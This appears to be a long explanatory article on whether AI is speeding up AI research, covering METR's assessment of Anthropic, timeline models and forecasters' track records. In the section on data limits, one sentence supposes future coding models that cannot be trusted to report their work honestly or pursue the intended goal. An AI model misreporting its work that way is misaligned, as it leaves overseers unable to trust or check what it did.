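It often isn't clear what the respondents thought they were estimating. "Twelve times as productive" could mean that they write code 12 times faster, that they would need 12 times as long to redo this week's work by hand, or that they are worth 12 people to Anthropic. After an earlier survey reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called for the company to publish the question and say how long respondents had spent answering it. It also called for Anthropic's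 leaders to give their own estimates of a precisely defined quantity.

Even so, a twelvefold uplift and a twofold pace of progress can both be true. In the invented company above, an uplift of 12 would make overall progress 2.2 times as fast.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. They wanted to know whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and what might stop it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

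METR got most of the data it asked for. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list, which includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models;
- the efficiency of training methods over time;
- the computing power used for training in different areas;
- headcount, and which staff were responsible for which advances;
- code output and spending on AI agents.

Two Anthropic specialists in measuring acceleration helped with the analysis. But as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, so it often had to work from data the company had collected.

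The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgment also draws on the interviews and the confidential data. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR attached no probability to this range, but it is still the better one to quote because the narrower interval assumes that the index measures the right thing and that the earlier rate is correct.

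The comparison period begins at about the time Epoch AI's public index starts rising faster. If both findings are right, Anthropic's pace has doubled on top of the 2024 speed-up.

### How firm is the 1.9?

METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it did the analysis. Any such test also requires choosing which models to count. When Epoch AI tested for acceleration in April, for example, it prepared its data in four ways. One kept only models that had beaten every earlier release, and another kept only the three largest developers' main numbered releases.

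The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. In the first case, the higher estimate would overstate the acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, which gives 1.9. If the old rate was really 13.6 points, the result is 1.4.

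The newest models also have a large effect on the estimate. METR's data included three unreleased ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. According to Zvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and its card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. Infobae reports that METR attributes its own higher figure to added data from newer, unreleased models. Since a few extra models can change the estimate this much, it could easily change again, in either direction.

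Outsiders saw less acceleration because they couldn't see the unreleased models. Zvi thinks the public models alone could reasonably be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and an unchanged rate of progress otherwise, but that the internal models rule out that reading. In May, Todd looked at the public evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and decided it was too early to tell, because Mythos was just one data point.

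### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that Anthropic didn't speed up by increasing its training compute (the computing power used to train models) faster than before. Steady growth in compute can't explain the speedup because it contributed just as much to the old pace. Todd suggested in May that Mythos might owe its abilities to an unusually large increase in compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain, but METR's finding makes this unlikely to explain the whole year's acceleration.

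Its best guess is that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but it calls this figure very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so the growth rate since October 2025 combines months when AI may have mattered little with more recent months when it probably mattered a lot.

The 80% is also easy to misread. Suppose Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the pace had instead risen to 1.3, the speedup from AI would be about 1.2 times, and if it had risen to 3, about 2.1 times.

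In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. This seems to conflict with METR's "about twice", but both could be true because Anthropic's claim compares research with AI to research without it, while METR's figure compares this year with earlier years.

Anthropic was less sure in private. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the confidential version of the August report put the central estimate of the acceleration just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the confidential report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)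 agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. Staff told METR that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although they saw "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon. METR found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

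Some people had expected a much smaller speed-up. Zvi notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's lower plausible figure of 1.3 matches the top of Greenblatt's range, so the study is strong evidence that there was some speed-up but much weaker evidence that it was more than modest.

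### Evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed.

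Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended these cuts in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could show other companies how to go faster, which would add to the risks METR is worried about. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

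Zvi reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, since METR's staff estimated about two after seeing all of it. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. Readers are therefore relying mostly on METR's judgment.

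There are some reasons to trust that judgment. METR relies on donations, doesn't take payment from the companies it evaluates, and has criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the company's February Risk Report, which had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR didn't think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

There are also reasons for caution. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that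 the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November. Investors may well like a company whose progress has doubled, although a finding that its technology is getting riskier faster could also put them off.

### Does it apply to messier work?

METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. It gives reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration:

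- AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers.
- Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.
- Causes other than AI may matter more than METR thinks.

The estimate of AI progress may also be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, more automation could speed up progress further, and AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than models' real-world effects. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, which makes the newest scores harder to interpret.

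Naam's data from OpenAI and Google suggest much slower progress on real work than on benchmarks. He says he uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed, so his argument doesn't show that METR's 1.9 is wrong. Models could be improving twice as fast at checkable tasks while improving slowly at the work people give them. A forecast of automated AI research therefore depends on how much of that research is checkable. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing monthly figures on how often its staff accept, correct or discard its models' work on real research tasks.

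### What revenue and adoption add

Revenue has an advantage over benchmarks because customers pay for work they want done. In May, Todd counted revenue among the signs of a possible acceleration, as it seemed to be growing faster at the leading AI companies because of Anthropic. In August, Reuters reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

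A company's revenue can triple without any improvement in its models if three times as many customers sign up, and many of them may just be starting to use tools that have existed for a year. Revenue can also stall while models improve, if competition drives down prices or the company runs out of computing power to serve its customers. Revenue is more useful to forecasters for predicting future progress, because it pays for chips and researchers, than for measuring how capable the models are now.

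Adoption has similar problems as a measure. Nearly half of developers in a 2025 Stack Overflow survey said they used AI tools every day, but that doesn't show how much the tools helped. Better evidence comes from what people would give up to keep using AI. METR asked technical workers how much money they would want in return for losing access to their tools, and the developers who refused to join its follow-up trial turned down paid work rather than code without AI. But they may simply find the work more pleasant with AI, or they may misjudge how much it helps. The developers in the first trial were sure that AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

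## How are measurements turned into dates?

To get a date from a measurement, a forecaster has to choose the level it must reach and estimate how fast it will get there. The simplest estimate assumes that the recent trend continues. Suppose the best model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) is *h* hours, doubles every *D* days and has to reach *H* hours. Then

wait = *D* × log₂(*H* / *h*)

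In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. A working month of 167 hours is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7 doublings from 16 hours. The table uses three doubling times: 89 days, METR's figure for the period since 2024; 207 days, from its original study; and 120 days, roughly the rate that *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gives for models released in 2024 and 2025.

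| Target | Doublings | Every 89 days | Every 120 days | Every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | 3.4 | Early 2027 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Working month, 80% success | 6.0 | Summer 2027 | Early 2028 | Summer 2029 |
| Working year, 50% success | 7.0 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |

The second row assumes that the 80% horizon stays at a sixth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5.

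All nine dates start from the same measurement, yet they span three years. They depend far more on the target and the doubling time than on the starting point. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, every date would move earlier by only one doubling time, which is three to seven months.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) made the same kind of calculation with 170-day doublings and put 80% reliability on month-long tasks four years away, in about 2029. Extending the trend that far is risky, according to the post, because growth in computing power would probably be slowing by the end of the period, while horizons might by then be growing faster than exponentially.

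### Would a month-long horizon be enough?

None of these dates is a date for AGI. METR mostly uses tidy software tasks, and a model could do a month of such work without being able to run a project or a sales team. Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that people had read METR's original trend as proof of AGI within five years, when the trend had little bearing on AGI.

The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. A 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then correspond to about 320 hours on these tasks. Models' horizon on them may therefore already exceed a working month, though AI companies still employ researchers.

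The same post estimates that the horizon is two or three times *shorter* on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. Naam finds a much bigger gap. He calculates from the companies' published figures that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on capability scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because a company's own staff know the code and finish tasks faster than the contractors METR timed. Naam estimates that this accounts for up to a tenfold difference, which leaves much of the gap unexplained.

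A 33-fold gap is only five doublings. The 80% horizon must double 9.3 times to grow from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a working month. At the three rates in the table, it would get there in early 2029, late 2029 or early 2032, about one and a half to two and a half years later than the dates in the second row. These dates assume that horizons on real work grow as fast as METR's, which Naam disputes.

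The effect of a given horizon on AI research is also hard to predict. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that companies would need models with horizons of around six months to speed up their research and development about twofold, and expected such models in early 2028 if the pace held. METR estimated an acceleration of about that size at Anthropic in October 2026, when horizons were probably far shorter. Even a perfect forecast of horizons could therefore have put the speedup more than a year too late.

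### Biological anchors

Before there were time horizons to extend, the best-known forecasts extended computing power. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 asked when developers would be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* and a later post on the same blog describe the method, which in simplified form goes like this:

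1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take, with current methods, to train a neural network that does as much. (GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ operations.)
3. Reduce that number each year to allow for better algorithms.
4. Project how much computation developers will be able to buy, from the price of chips and the size of budgets.
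5. Find the year in which they can buy enough.

Cotra made several different guesses at the amount required and took a weighted average. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, concludes that most of this held up remarkably well. AI did improve mainly through larger amounts of computation, and Cotra came close on both spending and chip prices. The big error was in step 3, where she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. The true figure was about 200%. The post relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data. On those figures, the computing power used for training grew 3.6-fold each year and algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold, so *effective compute*, the product of the two, grew about 10.7-fold a year.

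Because growth compounds, that one error changes the forecast date by many years. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, developers would reach that level in 11.7 years. If algorithms improve by only 30% a year and nothing else changes, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year and developers would need 17.9 years.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major component of her forecast. Her main source found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a system nobody has built. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had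 become easy.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubts that one bad parameter explains why Cotra's forecast missed. When Cotra later shortened her forecast, she made about five changes to the model, and none was simply to raise the rate of algorithmic progress. With so many adjustable inputs, a forecaster could unknowingly settle on values that give a respectable date. The commenter couldn't show that this had happened, and it would be hard to show for any model of this kind.

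Nobody can yet say that the 2050s estimate was wrong. Astral Codex Ten judges the date by what forecasters believe now, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still give a median of 2050 for their version of AGI. The report also did not claim to settle the matter. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the report for assumptions it explicitly did not make about how transformative AI would be built.

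Tom Davidson updated the approach in 2023 to account for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra had moved to 2040 by 2022. She now works at METR, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her saying that some recent evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

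### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's model keeps the idea of effective compute and drops the brain. It sets its threshold from what AI systems can already do, and it includes Davidson's feedback from AI to AI research. Roughly, it works like this:

1. Project effective compute from trends in chips, research staff and algorithms.
2. Convert effective compute into capability. In the August 2026 version, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which stood at 161 and was rising by 15 points a year.
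3. Estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AI that a company would rather keep than its software engineers) needs.
4. As AI gets closer to that threshold, let it do more of the coding, so that researchers improve algorithms faster.
5. Do the same for *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. Eli Lifland's central guess is that the best researchers' taste is worth about four times the median researcher's. When AI has better taste than the best humans and can also code, it is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).
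6. Feed the better algorithms back into step 1.

Each forecaster gives a range for every uncertain input, and the group runs the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. The resulting dates form the probability distribution.

一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (roughly, "Will AGI come in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034?"), reports that the December 2025 version gave representative dates of May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The article attributes these late dates to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. The group gave a different explanation in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the one behind *AI 2027*, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. A year later, METR's findings suggested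 that the group had moved in the wrong direction.

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa built a simpler version with eight parameters. According to METR's *Notes*, this version predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

### Three ways to find the Automated Coder

Step 3 originally relied on time horizons. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged two problems with this in August. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and the forecast date depends heavily on the answer.

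The August version added two more methods. One uses revenue, which had risen tenfold for every 15 index points. This method requires guessing how much a company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder. The group prefers the other method, which uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

A simple version of the uplift method extrapolates the gain from AI, which is uplift minus 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. Daniel Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

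| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | Early 2030 |

The threshold matters little, which is an advantage over time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's central value, makes the date four months later. The other two inputs matter a lot, and the evidence for them is poor. An uplift of 4 is the average from Anthropic's staff survey in April, and 1.2 is about what METR's trial found for returning developers in late 2025. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from the same staff surveys, in which average uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and includes a correction for Mythos Preview being unusually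 good. Kokotajlo argued that a constant bias in the surveys wouldn't hide such fast growth. But the surveys would also show fast growth if staff overestimated more as the tools got more impressive.

Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He also compared the world with the *AI 2027* scenario. The group judged that real progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, and at 75% the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it may seem, because he chose the inputs for all of them himself. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

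### The November revision

That confidence lasted three months. Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's November assessment of Anthropic as showing that AI had caused a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The group estimated that AI's acceleration of research was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

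They then estimated the arrival of the SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty in the inputs |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
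| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027, depending on when automation began to matter |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can sustain acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

The last method starts from the old model, discards every run that doesn't match METR's estimate, and looks at when the remaining runs reach a SAR. This is sensible if the model is basically right, but the remaining runs come from the far tail of what the forecasters had thought plausible. If the model has the wrong structure, those runs may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the runs that met both conditions had slower growth between May and November than most of the runs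 that matched November alone.

The methods' close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use Anthropic's figures or METR's reading of them. One mistake there would affect several rows. If Anthropic's true pace is at the bottom of METR's plausible range, AI contributes a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, and much of the case for the revision disappears.

To explain why the model had been so wrong, Lifland and colleagues considered different input values and changes to the model's structure, but they called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Their August post contains possible clues. Brendan Halstead had warned there that the data on computing power and other inputs dated from the previous December, and that a rumoured backlog of improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, might produce unusually fast progress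 in 2026. He also cited preliminary results suggesting that Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

Lifland's median for the SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. In August he had set his forecast later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes, but the next big surprise pointed to an earlier date. Unknown mistakes are a good reason to widen a forecast, but not to move it earlier or later.

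Others were less convinced. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default when it was only a possibility. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions as saying that METR's heavily redacted report "is missing too much".

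### Exponential, or faster?

Much of the argument over dates is about the shape of the curve. Suppose the time horizon is 16 hours in March 2026 and the first doubling takes 120 days. If every later doubling also takes 120 days, the horizon reaches a working year in mid-2028. It gets there in late 2027 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In that case the doubling times add up to 120 / 0.1 = 1,200 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in mid-2029, whereas with a constant doubling time it always stays finite.

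That date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, because the formula contains only the first doubling time and the 10%. A model that began at one minute would reach an infinite horizon on the same day. A forecaster who uses such a curve needs a good reason for the 10% other than past data, since several accelerating curves did almost as well as straight lines in Epoch AI's test.

The main theoretical reason to expect acceleration is that AI helps to build better AI. Whether the acceleration can sustain itself depends on two opposing effects. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but better AI lets them do more research. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes *b* times as much research as the last, and the resulting AI lets a company do research *a* times as fast. Each doubling then takes *b*/*a* times as long as the one before.

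| *b*/*a* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.25 | 12 months | 15 months | 18.8 months | 23.4 months |

In the first row, progress would become infinitely fast within four years, so something outside the formula would have to stop it. In the last row, progress from algorithms gradually slows even though AI does more and more of the research. Limited computing power pushes a company towards the last row, because ten times as many ideas help less if it can't run more experiments.

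We can't tell from METR's estimate which row Anthropic is in, because AI can make research 1.7 times as fast and still fail to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote a note for METR on a new paper that models this problem, including whether the feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Davidson's date in the earlier table applies only if the feedback is that strong.

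Even self-sustaining feedback takes time to take effect. The August version of the AI Futures Model added a delay for training new models that use better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. In a quarter of his runs, Halstead also required at least six months between the Automated Coder and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, to allow for sequential steps that the model leaves out. The model also omits AI's help with designing and making chips, which could speed up progress, and both he and Lifland adjusted their forecasts to allow for it.

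### The case for slowing down

The fast progress since 2024 may have come from sources that are running out, such as reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute, companies could scale it up much faster than their total computing power. Suppose it uses 10% of the total and grows tenfold a year while the total grows 3.6-fold. Its share reaches 28% after one year and 77% after two, so it can't grow tenfold in the third year, and from then on it can grow only as fast as the total.

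The philosopher Toby Ord argues, according to *METR Time Horizons*, that recent gains have come mainly from spending more on inference, the computation a model uses while it works on a task. If so, part of the apparent trend in ability is a trend in how much people pay per answer. Raising spending from one cent to ten dollars per task can buy an impressive improvement, but another thousandfold increase would bring it to $10,000 per task, which few customers would pay. Progress would then fall back to its rate before 2024.

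The post's author thought the most likely outcome was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, with horizons returning to doubling every seven months. If horizons double every 89 days until the start of 2027 and then slow to that rate, the working-month horizon still arrives in early 2027, but the working-year horizon slips from late 2027 to early 2029. The slowdown wouldn't undo earlier gains. By the post's calculation, two years of faster growth left horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, which is about two years of progress at the old rate.

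The evidence so far on whether a slowdown has begun is mixed. Commenters on the post noticed that the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier, slower growth rate after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, even as the 50% horizon rose sharply. Naam's data on real work also fit a slowdown, but METR's findings at Anthropic don't, at least for well-specified tasks. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause there, but not Ord's explanation, since inference is a separate expense. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed.

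Cost sets a later limit on the growth of training compute. If compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, it will be 168 times larger in four years, and cheaper chips will offset only part of the added cost. *METR Time Horizons* projects that continuing to scale after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If growth in compute then fell to 1.5-fold a year while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would take about 18 months to grow tenfold, compared with 12 months now. The real slowdown would probably be worse, because researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. This is one reason some people at AI companies have described their AGI timelines as having two peaks, one during the build-out and another much later.

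Data could also run short. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improve in step with algorithms, and Lifland guesses that modelling them separately would lengthen timelines a bit, mainly where companies can't rely fully on AI-generated data. Halstead raises the possibility that companies will have capable coding models they can't trust to report their work honestly or pursue the right goal. People would still have to spend time checking that work, so uplift could stop growing even while benchmark scores kept rising.

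## Who has predicted AI milestones accurately?

Since about 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. METR's November findings, for example, showed faster progress than the AI Futures Project had expected. Robots, self-driving cars and AI's effects on jobs have often come later than people predicted. No group has yet shown that it can get both kinds of forecast right.

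### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists all three predictions. It includes only predictions that failed or are still open, so we can't use it to work out how often early researchers were right.

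In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed a database of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They concluded that experts contradicted each other, and that expert predictions resembled both those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed. But according to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), errors in the analysis cast doubt on the comparison between experts and non-experts.

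The predictions differ by about a century, so many of them must be wrong by decades. AI Impacts suspects that the people whose predictions get recorded are too optimistic. It guesses that people who volunteer predictions give dates up to a decade earlier than people who answer surveys, and that groups selected for optimism, such as people who chose to work on AI, give dates about two decades earlier than others.

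### AI researchers' forecasts from 2016

In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The researchers estimated how many years it would be until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that a leading company could take less than a year to build a system that does it.

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) compares the survey's median answers with what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023. Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, while the surveyed researchers had expected about nine.

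To calculate a Brier score, Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest of the three probabilities, or up to 10% if it was lower than that. For example, the researchers gave AI a 10% chance of writing good Python code within three years and a 50% chance within ten. Levermore allowed five and a half years, which falls between the two, so he counted the forecast as 10%. He judged that AI had done it, so the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome was 0.81.

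AI Impacts has two copies of Levermore's analysis online, one with a score of 0.19 and one with 0.21. Both are dated 1 March 2023, so it isn't clear which is later. The better figure is probably 0.21, since applying his method to the table of milestones in the second copy gives that result. The choice hardly matters, because changing his verdict on the Python milestone alone would lower the score from 0.21 to 0.19.

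The researchers' score of 0.21 is not impressive, because giving all 32 milestones the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22, though the rounding does count against them. Randomly shuffling their forecasts among the milestones would have scored worse, 0.27 on average, so they had some idea of what would come first. They were also about right on the overall pace. Levermore found that their score would have been worse if they had expected everything either to take 1.5 times as long or to come 1.5 times sooner.

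AI progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. They gave robots even odds of folding laundry as well as a person by early 2022, but Levermore judged that none could a year later. Their median forecast was that AI would take 35 years to win the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students (2051), and 50 years to come up with and prove top theorems (2066).

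### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Superforecasters earned their reputation in geopolitical tournaments, where they forecast world events over months. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that, 300 days ahead, they could predict which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead (reported in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). But it was unclear whether this skill would carry over to AI.

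The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the best test so far. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes how it worked:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
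2. They discussed them in groups of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate.
4. Everyone made individual forecasts again.

Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

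| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

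The experts did better on all four questions, but neither group did well. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95, where the worst possible is 1, and the experts' 8.6% gives 0.84. Four questions is a small sample, and three of them measure how well language models do on written tests, so one unexpectedly good generation of models could have caused most of the error.

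The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines did.

Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants. But individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts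 was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

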